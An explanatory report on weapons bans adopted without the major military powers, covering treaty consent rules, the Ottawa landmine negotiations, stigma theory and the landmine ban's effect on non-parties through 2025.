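# Weapons bans adopted without the major military powers, and whether the model fits superintelligence

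## How states can ban a weapon that the strongest militaries keep

Three treaties in force each ban a type of weapon, although the states that rely on it most have never joined. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, prohibits anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or touches them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions prohibits weapons that scatter many small explosives over an area. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) took effect in 2021. The United States, Russia and China have not joined any of the three.

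Middle powers, which have diplomatic or economic weight but are not among the leading military powers, led the negotiations together with civil society groups. They knew the main owners of the weapons would stay away. They hoped to create stigma, meaning disapproval strong enough that anyone who has, makes or uses the weapon has to justify it and faces consequences. Critics reply that such treaties are symbolic, changing what the parties say but not how anyone behaves.

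Some proposals apply the same approach to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at practically all intellectual tasks. A treaty would begin among non-developer states, those in which no company or agency is building AI at the frontier of capability.

### Consent, ratification and custom

No world legislature exists, so a treaty binds only the states that agree to it. Under Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty gives a state neither obligations nor rights without its consent. Article 35 adds that a state outside the treaty must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. India therefore has no treaty duty to destroy its landmines, however many other states have accepted one. Lawyers hardly dispute the principle. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the matching article of a later convention,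 calls it fundamental and notes that the drafters argued mostly over its consequences and exceptions.

States usually consent to a treaty in stages. Negotiators first adopt a text. States that sign it become signatories, but in most arms treaties signing alone does not bind them to the full terms. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must still avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. A state consents to the whole treaty by ratifying it, often after a vote in its parliament. The treaty enters into force when the condition in its text is met, commonly a set number of ratifications, and the states that have ratified it are then its parties. Years can pass between adoption and entry into force, as with the Vienna Convention, which was adopted in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. Under Article 54, a party may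 later leave in the way the treaty provides, as five European states did with the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026.

Customary law is the only legal way to bind a state without its consent. A rule becomes custom when states generally follow it and believe the law requires them to. Article 38 leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule could bind states outside the treaty in this way. However, most lawyers accept that a state is exempt if it persistently objects while the rule is forming.

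### Why one state can stop a ban

Two standing forums in Geneva deal with weapons of this kind, and both work by consensus. The Conference on Disarmament is a negotiating body of 65 states. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons. *From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026) explains that in both forums a single dissenting state can hold up everyone else. During the landmine debate of the 1990s, the United States, France and the United Kingdom preferred the Conference on Disarmament for that reason.

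In November 2026, the CCW's review conference considered a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. At the conference's midpoint, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

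*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text was weakened. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" had become an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At around two in the morning, the draft still said that states would negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed. A group of experts will report back in 2028.

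Løvold plainly wants binding rules and concludes that states should pursue them elsewhere, but the sequence of drafts matters more than that conclusion. Russia gave up very little during the week, while the majority, including committed supporters such as Austria, Brazil and Ireland, made the concessions. A Brazilian diplomat explained, in a remark that Stanciuc relays, that they feared leaving with nothing. Under consensus, a state that is content with no agreement can wait while the others keep making concessions.

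There is still a serious argument for consensus, which is that the states that own the weapon take part in the negotiations and are bound by any rule they accept. When the CCW revised its landmine rules in 1996, it made only slight technical adjustments, in Kamnerdrat's judgment. Yet China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States all later accepted those rules, and none of the five has joined the Mine Ban Treaty.

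The alternative is a separate conference. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a text there, unless the same majority chooses another procedure. Governments that want a ban can convene such a conference, write its rules beforehand and outvote any state that tries to weaken the text. But they cannot bind a state that does not agree to join, so opponents can stay away or leave without any obligation under the treaty. All three bans came about outside the consensus forums, and none of them binds the states that refused to join.

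### Bans for people and bargains between rivals

Giving up a weapon that the strongest militaries keep makes sense only on a particular view of what disarmament is for. The arms control treaties of the Cold War were bargains. The United States gave up missiles because the Soviet Union did, each wanted ways to check on the other, and neither would have signed alone. If one side cheats or leaves such a treaty, the other loses its reason to comply. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows for this by letting any party suspend a multilateral treaty for itself when another party's serious breach radically changes the position of every party.

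Humanitarian disarmament means banning a weapon because of the harm it does to people, rather than to balance the forces of rivals. Its practitioners describe the aim as preventing and remedying the human suffering and environmental harm that arms cause, on the website that published *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026). On this view, a treaty can be worth having without the great powers, because clearing the mines from a Cambodian field makes it safe to plough even if Russia keeps its own stockpile.

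That reasoning fits some weapons better than others. Many states that joined the landmine ban had mines to destroy and land to clear, so their own compliance prevented injuries. A state without nuclear weapons has no warheads to give up, so if its renunciation protects anyone, it does so mainly by influencing the states that have them. The case for a nuclear ban therefore depends mainly on its effect on states that have not joined.

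### How a ban might reach a state that never joined

Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, uses the nuclear taboo, the widespread belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, to challenge a common view among scholars of international relations that the powerful make the rules of security for themselves. In the 1950s senior American officials expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought this was ultimately inevitable for the smaller, tactical ones. The United States opposed a taboo because it wanted to keep its claimed right to rely on the bomb. A grassroots movement, states without nuclear weapons and the United Nations pressed for one anyway. In Tannenwald's account, a tentative taboo emerged too early for the superpower stalemate of the 1960s to explain it. The case is a limited precedent because the taboo covers only use,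 has left the arsenals in place, and grew without any treaty that banned the weapon outright.

Stigma could spread from a treaty's parties to a non-party in several ways, the most familiar of which is through reputation. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, give three motives for a government to yield to the disapproval of its peers: it wants legitimacy, it wants to belong, and its leaders want to think well of themselves. Legitimacy abroad also adds to legitimacy at home, since citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say about it. They also suggest that states insecure about their standing will embrace new norms most eagerly. If so, reputation probably has the least influence on the great powers, which least need other countries' approval.

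An international norm can sway a government through domestic politics where foreign criticism cannot, because it gives a minority inside the country, whether in parliament, the press or the army, a standard to hold the government to. In Kamnerdrat's example from the landmine campaign, the charity Handicap International stirred up enough public anger about injured civilians that France dropped its preference for the Conference on Disarmament and backed the ban. France went on to join, though, and this should be harder in a state whose government has already refused. It also requires a public that can put pressure on its government.

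Allies that join a ban have more practical leverage over a military power that stays out. The three bans forbid parties to assist anyone in the prohibited conduct, so a party that hosts a non-party's troops or fights beside them must work out what it may store, transport or help to plan. A non-party that depends on coalitions may decide that the weapon is not worth these complications, but one that fights alone will not face them.

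Companies and their lenders can also change course without any change in their government's position. A manufacturer in a non-party state may sell to customers in party states or borrow from banks there, and may drop a banned weapon that is a small part of its business to protect the rest. Campaigners can sometimes pressure companies without going through governments, and Finnemore and Sikkink mention activists who did this to McDonald's over its sandwich boxes. Such pressure has little effect where a state arsenal makes the weapon with public money.

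The last route, customary international law, is probably the slowest. The states that a ban most needs to bind have the most reason to object, and they know how to do so. Tannenwald notes that the United States and other nuclear powers consistently voted against the UN resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal.

### The life cycle of a norm

Supporters of these treaties often assume that the routes reinforce one another once enough states have joined. The standard statement of that idea is Finnemore and Sikkink's norm "life cycle", which has three stages. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. In the first stage, emergence, committed people called norm entrepreneurs name a problem and persuade some governments to act on it. Their model entrepreneur is Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino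 in 1859 led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. In the second stage, the cascade, states adopt the norm quickly because other states have, often without pressure at home. In the third, internalization, the norm becomes so ordinary that nobody debates it.

A tipping point separates emergence from cascade. It rarely comes, on their reading of the evidence, before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Votes for women took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to reach twenty states, about a third of those then existing; some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Support for a landmine ban reached about sixty states in May 1997, again roughly a third, and by December more than 120 had signed the treaty. (The article has them ratifying it that month, but most ratifications came later.)

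Which states adopt the norm matters too. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's practical goal suffers without it. Britain and France were critical to the mine ban because they produced mines, whereas a country without mines was not. Some critical states have to join, but not all of them, and the norm cascade went ahead even though the United States refused. Finnemore and Sikkink also cite a hypothesis that norms against bodily harm to vulnerable people spread best, especially when the chain from cause to injury is short. Kamnerdrat blames the slow progress of the campaign against autonomous weapons, which began in 2013, partly on the lack of such a chain, since opponents could dismiss the harm as futuristic.

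The paper that proposed the tipping model acknowledges that nobody has explained why tipping occurs or can predict when it will, and that many norms never reach a tipping point. The one-third threshold describes a few successes and is not a law. The paper was written within a year of the landmine ban's adoption, before any party had left it. The model also measures a cascade by counting the states that adopt a norm. A third of the world's states, or even two thirds, could join a ban without a single critical state among them, and the count would not show whether any non-party had changed its conduct.

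### Telling stigma from symbolism

Something other than the number of ratifications has to decide whether a ban works on outsiders. For the treaties here, a ban is more than symbolic if it meets three conditions:

1. Non-parties change what they produce, trade, use or plan to use.
2. They start to justify themselves where they once felt no need to.
3. Military disinterest does not easily explain the change.

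The second condition comes from Finnemore and Sikkink, who treat justification as evidence that a norm exists. When the United States explained why it had to keep mines in South Korea, it acknowledged a standard it was not meeting. Without the norm, it would have had nothing to explain. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately separate justification from behaviour, and rightly, because a government can make excuses for decades and keep every weapon it has. Justification without any change in conduct shows that a stigma exists but is too weak to matter much.

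The third condition is the most demanding. Sceptics of the nuclear taboo hold that apparent moral restraint is ordinary prudence, and the same objection can be made to every ban, since armies may simply give up weapons they no longer want and take credit for it. Several kinds of evidence can count against this objection. Officers may have asked to keep the weapon, or the government may have paid for a substitute it would not otherwise have bought. The change may follow the treaty's timetable rather than the timing of a war or new technology. Tannenwald looks for the taboo in what officials say, both privately and publicly, and in whether they stop considering plans they once found plausible. If a weapon was already on its way out, though, lack of interest and stigma would lead to the same conduct in peacetime, and to different conduct when a state faces a threat against which the weapon would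 be useful.

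## The 1997 landmine ban: how it was negotiated

Until 1997, international law restricted how armies could use landmines but let them own as many as they liked. The 1980 protocol on mines to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) limited their use only "where feasible". A paper from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, concludes that the protocol put the needs of the armies that laid mines ahead of civilian lives and limbs. Mines stay live for decades after the soldiers leave. Florini gives the figures common at the time in *The Impact of Transnational Civil Society*, which were about 100 million mines in the ground, killing or maiming some 26,000 people a year. Nobody had counted the mines, and some estimates were twice as high.

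### From military need to civilian harm

Brem and Rutherford's *Comparing Landmines and Small-Arms Campaigns* traces the campaign to October 1991, when Bobby Mueller of the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and Thomas Gebauer of the aid group Medico International decided to bring together the organizations already speaking out about mines. A year later, six of them founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). The founders included Handicap International, Physicians for Human Rights and the Mines Advisory Group, whose staff saw the injuries firsthand.

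The campaign had no secretariat or central office. Its coordinator explains in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (Williams, 1999) that this was deliberate, because members then had to do the work themselves, each in the way that suited its own country. By 1999 more than 1,200 organizations in 80 countries had joined.

Armies defended mines as a military necessity, and they held most of the information needed to judge that claim. As Kamnerdrat describes, the Vietnam veterans' foundation and Human Rights Watch published their own assessments, which questioned whether mines gave much tactical advantage. Physicians for Human Rights and Human Rights Watch also presented field data from Cambodia showing that civilians made up the vast majority of casualties. This made mines a public health problem, on which doctors had as much authority as military officers. Diana, Princess of Wales,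 did the most to make the victims and their injuries widely known, and her death just before the final negotiations brought the conference extensive press coverage.

Some retired generals also disputed the military argument. The Christian Science Monitor's *World Corners US on Land Mine Pact* quoted General James Hollingsworth, who had commanded 13 American and South Korean divisions in the 1970s and designed the strategy for defending Seoul. He thought North Korean forces could easily clear anti-personnel mines with bombs and artillery, and called the mines "more or less a nuisance". General Tilelli, who took the opposite view, insisted that the army planned and marked its minefields. It is hard to tell whether the retired officers changed any government's mind, but they made it harder to dismiss the ban's supporters as ignorant of war.

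### Fourteen months from invitation to signature

The CCW's review conference ended on 3 May 1996 with a revised mines protocol that still permitted anti-personnel mines, although more than 40 states already supported a total ban. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, give a detailed history of what followed. Both attended the final negotiations for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and was campaigning for a ban. The ICRC particularly disliked the protocol's definition of an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, because a government could claim that an obvious anti-personnel mine had some other primary purpose.

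As the conference closed, Canada offered to host a meeting of states that wanted a ban. Fifty governments, including the United States, took full part in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, and 24 more sent observers. In his closing speech the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them all to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The invitation surprised the governments, and Williams recalls that even those committed to a ban were horrified. But they had just signed a declaration in favour of a ban, so they could hardly refuse to negotiate one.

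Austria circulated a first draft within weeks. In December the UN General Assembly voted by 157 to none, with ten abstentions, to urge states to conclude a ban treaty as soon as possible. The United States had sponsored the resolution, so supporting it did not mean accepting Canada's timetable. A core group of governments from several regions then steered the draft through a series of meetings known as the Ottawa process. The attendance figures below come from Maslen and Herby, except those for Oslo, which come from a report on that conference, *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997).

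| Meeting in 1997 | Governments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, February | 111 | Comments on the first Austrian draft |
| Bonn, April | 121 | No agreement on how to check compliance |
| Brussels, June | 156 | 97 signed a declaration for a total ban |
| Oslo, September | 90 participants, 32 observers | Text adopted |
| Ottawa, December | 121 signatories | Treaty opened for signature |

In Vienna the ICRC answered the objection that major powers would stay out by arguing that no important treaty on the laws of war had attracted every state from the start. Two major powers voted against the 1899 ban on dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body, yet the great majority of states had observed it. Rutherford, in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, adds that both negotiations were quick and relied on majority voting. But the comparison is limited, because an army that gave up dum-dum bullets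 still had ordinary ones, whereas the United States maintained in 1997 that it had no substitute ready for its mines.

### Rules that protected a total ban

The Brussels Declaration called for a comprehensive ban on the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Norway, which hosted the Oslo negotiations, let only governments that had endorsed the declaration participate fully and vote. Others could attend as observers, as Russia and India did. Velin lists China in neither group. Japan, Spain, Venezuela and Kuwait were full participants even though they were not ready to sign.

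Norway borrowed its voting rules from the conference that had drafted the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions. If the participants could not reach consensus, two thirds of them could decide, so a few opponents could not block the treaty. They never voted, but the chairman, Jakob Selebi of South Africa, could judge where the majority lay and move on. African states made up about a third of the participants, and some of them, such as Mozambique and Angola, were among the most heavily mined countries in the world. They wanted no exceptions, and the rule helped them keep the treaty strict, because if they held together, no American amendment could get the two thirds it needed.

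Article 19 forbids reservations, which are statements that exempt a state from part of a treaty it joins. In Oslo, several governments tried and failed to delete this article or add an exception for armed conflict. A state could still publish its own interpretation of the text. When Canada ratified, for example, it declared that merely taking part in a UN operation alongside a country outside the treaty that used mines would not count as assisting that use.

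The treaty is also short, with 22 articles and no technical annex. The revised CCW protocol needed a complex annex to describe which anti-personnel mines were acceptable, and a total ban made such an annex unnecessary.

### What the United States asked for in Oslo

On 18 August 1997, two weeks before the conference opened, the United States announced that it would take part. With Korea in mind, it proposed an exception for "activities in support of a United Nations command" where such a command had concluded an armistice.

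The Americans also wanted to change the definition of an anti-personnel mine to exempt a weapon that scatters anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together. The draft already allowed anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with an anti-tank mine. Under the American proposal, an anti-personnel mine lying "near" an anti-tank mine would have counted as one of these devices. Delegates asked how near it had to be, and one negotiator compared the idea to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

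The United States also asked for a long delay before the ban took full effect, a right to leave the treaty if attacked, and permission for parties to keep someone else's mines on their territory. The last exception would have covered American stocks in allied countries.

The Arms Control Association reported that during the talks the delegation dropped the explicit exception for Korea and asked for a nine-year deferral instead. The deferral would have started at signature according to The Independent, but at ratification according to The Spokesman-Review. President Clinton later gave 2006 as the date under negotiation for Korea, which fits The Independent's account. The Spokesman-Review calculated that full compliance could have taken 19 years, including the ten that the draft already allowed for phasing out mines.

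The Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, called Clinton to discuss dropping every American demand except a long deferral. The ICBL and the strictest governments denounced the idea. On 16 September the Americans asked for another 24 hours to look for support. The next day the head of their delegation, Eric Newsom, announced that they had found none, and the other delegates approved the draft, according to RFE/RL (1997).

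Australia, Germany and Spain would have accepted some of the American demands. Most participants refused because one exception would have made others hard to resist. Another government had asked to keep using mines "under exceptional circumstances for its national security", and the conference had rejected the request as a threat to the whole treaty. Delegates also believed China and Russia would not sign any clear ban in the near future, so a weaker text would not persuade them to join.

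It might not have brought in the United States either. Close observers told Velin that the American position had barely moved in a year and a half. *The Campaign to Ban Landmines* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1997) quotes Senator Patrick Leahy, the most prominent supporter of a ban in Congress, complaining that the American delegation had gone to Oslo with demands that "had no chance of being accepted".

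The American objections had some substance. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, said that he could not "in good conscience" sign. In the speech, which Velin reprints at greater length, he said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of a million, only 27 miles from Seoul. He added that the mines that helped protect them lay in a demilitarized zone with no villages or civilians. If he was right about the zone, those mines were doing little of the harm that had prompted the campaign. But his argument applied only to Korea, and the conference was writing a rule for every border.

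Clinton also complained that the treaty allowed other countries' anti-tank systems but banned the American one. The treaty permits anti-handling devices on anti-tank mines, even though they can kill people, because they go off only when someone intentionally disturbs the mine. The anti-personnel mines in the American system would explode under anyone who came across them.

Refusing these demands meant losing the world's strongest military power, but most campaigners seem to have thought it worthwhile. An *International Herald Tribune* analysis, which RFE/RL quoted in a press review, found them more relieved that the Americans had not inserted loopholes than dismayed that the United States would stay out of the treaty.

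### What the treaty requires

Each party promises that it will never lay anti-personnel mines, whatever the circumstances. It also may not develop or make them, obtain or store them, pass them to anyone else, or help others do any of these things. The definition leaves out the word "primarily" and covers homemade devices that work as anti-personnel mines. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal. Parties may keep anti-personnel mines to train people in detection and clearance, but no more than "the minimum number absolutely necessary". Several governments took this to mean one or two thousand. An observer told Velin that Italy had elsewhere spoken of 200,000.

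The treaty's preamble shows how far the debate had moved from military need. The United States and the United Kingdom did not want the preamble to imply that anti-personnel mines are indiscriminate by nature, since they had argued for years that the problem was irresponsible use. They lost, and the preamble bases the ban partly on the principle that armies must distinguish between civilians and combatants. Austria's first draft had gone further by calling mines excessively injurious and indiscriminate in the operative text. Austria removed those words after some governments objected that the wording made past use sound illegal.

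The treaty gives each party four years to destroy its stockpile. The first Austrian draft allowed one year and the second three, while Chile, Spain and Finland wanted much longer than four. The first draft allowed five years for clearing mined land, which was unrealistic for the worst-affected countries and might have kept them from joining. The final text allows ten, and a party that needs longer can request extensions of up to ten years at a time. It must explain the delay and its human and economic consequences, and the parties decide by majority vote. Britain, with the Falkland Islands in mind, had asked for land of little economic value to be exempt from clearance, but the treaty contains no such exception.

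The duty to help victims is looser. Each party "in a position to do so" must assist with their care, rehabilitation, and return to social and economic life, the last of which was included at the ICBL's suggestion. The treaty sets no deadline or amount, and in practice each government judges what it can afford. The conference rejected a proposal to place victim assistance among the general obligations in Article 1. Even so, many negotiators considered the article on victim assistance revolutionary. Some negotiators came from campaign groups, as at least four national delegations (those of Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) included a representative of a non-governmental organization.

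Parties must also report on their stockpiles, mined areas and progress in destroying mines. The first report is due within 180 days of the treaty taking effect for that party, and later reports are due by 30 April each year. Participants expected from the beginning that many governments would miss these deadlines.

Compliance was the hardest subject to negotiate, and it takes up the treaty's longest article. Germany wanted something close to the inspections of traditional arms control. Mexico at first wanted no verification at all, and the ICRC urged governments not to let the issue hold up the ban. Under the compromise, a party that suspects another of cheating can send it a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other party has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the matter goes to the next annual meeting, or to a special meeting if a third of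 the parties agree. The meeting can vote by majority to send a fact-finding mission at 72 hours' notice, for up to 14 days. After the mission reports, the parties can ask the suspected state to address the problem and can suggest further steps under international law. The treaty provides no permanent inspectors and no automatic penalty.

Stronger verification might not have achieved much. A senior diplomat who was not in Oslo told Velin that mines are easy to smuggle, hide and make without a large factory. Weak verification also matters less in a humanitarian ban than in a bargain between rivals, though a party that shares a border with a hostile army would still have reason to worry. The treaty does allow parties to withdraw.

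### Whom the campaigners spoke for

In December 1997, governments signed the treaty in Ottawa, 121 of them by Williams's count and 122 by Florini's. Japan signed, though it had hesitated in Oslo. Its foreign minister, Keizo Obuchi, had said in September that it would be contradictory to pay for mine clearance in Cambodia while rejecting the ban. The treaty needed 40 ratifications to enter into force, which it did on 1 March 1999.

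The campaign and Williams shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. Williams and Axworthy both made large claims about the role of non-governmental organizations (NGOs). *The Landmine Ban and NGOs* opens with Axworthy telling campaigners in Oslo that their involvement was helping to build "a profound democratization of international politics". Williams later told the signing ceremony in Ottawa that NGOs were together "a superpower", according to Prospect's *The backlash against NGOs*.

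In *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines* (2000), the legal scholar Kenneth Anderson disputes that the treaty came "from below" or made international law more democratic. He sees it as a step in the growth of a transnational elite at the expense of real democracy, which he thinks can only be local. He has also asked who elected the international campaign groups, and has observed that most have little direct connection with large numbers of people.

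In *Does the Involvement of Global Civil Society Make International Decision-Making More Democratic?*, Glasius (2006) studied the negotiations for the International Criminal Court, where campaign groups had a similar role. She largely concedes the point about representation, agreeing that the groups are no substitute for a parliament and have, in a phrase she borrows, "a voice not a vote". She defends them instead because they reported on closed meetings, supplied small delegations with legal experts and publicized how many states supported each proposal, which drew attention away from the great powers. But she also found that the main coalition had little internal debate, and that groups opposed to the court were mostly absent.

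Schmitz replies to Anderson more directly in *International NGOs*. He accepts that campaign groups are not elected, but argues that their legitimacy rests only partly on claiming to represent people, and that what matters is how they speak for others. In *What NGO Accountability Means*, Anderson argues that criticism has made these groups less open about claiming to represent people, but that they have not given up the claim because they still want a role in global government that depends on it.

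Anderson is right to criticize the claim that the treaty expressed the will of humanity, since China and India, which together had more than a third of the world's population, did not sign it. His criticism is weaker against the treaty itself. The ICBL attended the Oslo conference as an observer without a vote. Governments adopted the text, and it bound only those that later chose to ratify it. The campaign also based its case for a ban on evidence about injuries, which could be sound regardless of who had collected it.

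A related criticism is harder to answer. Beier points out that people from many of the most heavily mined areas had little voice in the campaign, even though it drew much of its authority from claiming to speak for global civil society. The African governments in Oslo partly filled that gap by insisting on the strictest text, but Angolan diplomats could not fully speak for Angolan farmers.

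## What the landmine ban changed among states that never joined

The Mine Ban Treaty has no inspectors, so the fullest record of who makes, trades and lays mines comes from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which demanded the ban. In June 1998 the ICBL began an annual survey of every country, including those that had not joined the treaty. The ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) says it is not an inspection regime. Its researchers rely on public information and stay out of war zones. The ICBL's bias runs in both directions, because it wants the ban to succeed but also has every reason to publicize violations.

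The 2026 edition appeared on 24 November. It counts 162 parties, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), after five European states left and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined. That leaves 35 states outside the treaty.

### Stocks, production and trade

States that joined the treaty have destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines. Of the 166 members in 2025, 94 had destroyed stocks, and nearly all the others had none to destroy. Greece and Ukraine still hold mines they were due to destroy by 2008 and 2010, respectively.

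Non-parties have no such duty, and most publish little about what they hold. Earlier editions of the survey put Russia's stock before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine at about 26 million mines, Pakistan's at about 6 million, India's and China's at up to 5 million each, and the United States' at about 3 million. By these rough estimates, the five states held about 45 million mines in total.

More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. Landmine Monitor 2025 lists 12 producers, none of which has joined the treaty: Armenia, China, Cuba, India, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making or developing mines now. The other eight stay on the list because they have never promised to stop permanently. Most former producers stopped and joined the treaty, but Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United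 States stopped without joining. Ukraine is the only treaty member suspected of production, because companies and individuals there seem to be making mines for the war.

Open trade between governments had nearly ended by the time the treaty took effect, and for 25 years the ICBL's researchers found little beyond small, unacknowledged deals. Stigma may not fully explain this. The treaty bars its parties from acquiring mines, so once most of the world had joined, an exporter outside the treaty had lost most of its lawful customers, even if its own government had no objection to the weapon. Open trade resumed in late 2024, when the United States announced two transfers to Ukraine. Iran, another non-party, has recently advertised anti-personnel mines for export.

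### Use and casualties

From 2018 to 2021, each annual edition of the survey confirmed new mine use by only one government, that of Myanmar, which is outside the treaty and has laid mines every year since the survey began. The survey added Russia in 2022. The 2025 edition reports that four governments outside the treaty used mines, Russia and Myanmar extensively in war and Iran and North Korea along their borders. ABC News reports that the 2026 edition names the same four. Among the parties to the treaty, Ukraine has also used mines, on a scale outsiders cannot measure, and Thailand has accused Cambodia of laying them along their disputed border, which Cambodia denies.

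Four is a small share of the states outside the treaty, but most of the others were not fighting a war in which they might have wanted mines, so their restraint is weak evidence that the ban influenced them.

The casualty figures need more care because they combine mines with unexploded shells and bombs, and cover all countries. The lowest annual total on record is about 3,500, in 2013. By 2016 the number had more than doubled. It later fell, then rose again to 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports at least 1,955 deaths in 2025, and MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) adds that 84 percent of the casualties were civilians.

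Two non-parties, Myanmar with 1,891 casualties and Syria with 1,602, account for just over half of the 2025 total and most of the recent increase. Casualties in Myanmar rose from 545 in 2022 to 1,003 in 2023 and 2,029 in 2024, according to BNI's *Myanmar records world’s highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor*. The worldwide total rose by only about 500 in 2024, according to Arab News' *Landmine casualties swell amid ban challenges* (2025), so casualties outside Myanmar must have fallen. Most of the 2025 increase came from Syria, where people were returning to mined land after the Assad government fell.

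Casualty figures do not establish that the treaty protects people in the countries that join. In 2024, 36 of the 52 countries with casualties were parties, the worst affected of them being Afghanistan (624) and Ukraine (293). Many of those people stepped on mines laid decades earlier, or on homemade ones laid by armed groups, which used mines in ten party states. Homemade mines caused 2,077 casualties that year, more than any other type. The figure most relevant to governments is the 1,540 casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011.

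### American policy since 1992

The United States is the best test of whether the ban influenced states that never joined, because it took part in the Oslo talks, refused to sign the resulting treaty and has had to explain its policy ever since. Its earliest restraint came before the treaty, so the treaty did not cause it. Congress suspended exports of anti-personnel mines in October 1992, at Senator Leahy's urging, and kept renewing the suspension.

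US presidents set the rules on use, and those rules have changed each time the White House changed party. The rules depend largely on whether a mine is persistent (stays live indefinitely) or non-persistent (destroys or deactivates itself after a set time), though the treaty bans both.

| Policy | Where American forces could use anti-personnel mines | Aim of joining the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 1997, Clinton | Korea only from 2003, and nowhere from 2006 if substitutes were ready | Yes, by 2006, if substitutes were ready |
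| 2004, Bush | Non-persistent mines anywhere; no persistent mines after 2010 | No |
| 2014, Obama | Korea only | Yes, no date |
| 2020, Trump | Non-persistent mines anywhere | No |
| 2022, Biden | Korea only | Yes, no date |
| 2025, Trump | Non-persistent mines anywhere | No |

US conduct was steadier than US policy. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that, until 2024, the United States transferred no banned mines, produced no new ones and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also paid more than any other country to clear other countries' minefields.

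The Obama policy is the one most plainly connected to the treaty. According to Just Security, the administration announced an immediate end to production and acquisition on 27 June 2014, the last day of a conference in Mozambique where the parties were reviewing the treaty. It also said it was "diligently" looking for ways to join eventually. The conference, rather than any war or new weapon, explains the June date. The limit on use followed in September, according to Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines*.

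In 2020 the Department of Defense withdrew the Obama policy, citing "today's operational challenges" and an internal study from 2018. Biden restored most of it in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The American rule became stricter just after a large land war in Europe had made mines look more useful, which suggests that military demand alone does not set the policy. But Biden gave up little, since no American troops were fighting in Ukraine and the policy still allowed mines in Korea.

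### The transfers to Ukraine

*U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) reports that Biden approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine in November 2024. His administration announced a second transfer in December. It called the decision a "limited exception" and sent only non-persistent mines. Ukraine was a party to the landmine ban, which prohibited it from accepting them.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said that Russian attacks now began with soldiers on foot instead of armored vehicles, and that the Ukrainians needed something to slow them down (The Moscow Times, 2024). If that was the whole reason for supplying mines, the United States had held them back only while nobody needed them.

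The timing suggests that the stigma against anti-personnel mines, or at least a policy it had helped produce, delayed their supply to Ukraine. Washington agreed to send them only in November 2024, almost two years after Russia sent waves of infantry at the city of Bakhmut. By then it had already supplied tanks, cluster munitions and long-range missiles. The effect was limited, since the administration, which had promised to work toward joining the treaty, broke a 32-year pause on mine exports in its last weeks, when Ukraine was losing ground.

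### The reversal of December 2025 and the war in Iran

On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo ending the Biden policy, and his department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2025), began a 90-day review. The treaty's parties were holding their annual meeting in Geneva that week but did not learn of the memo there, because The Washington Post first reported it on 19 December.

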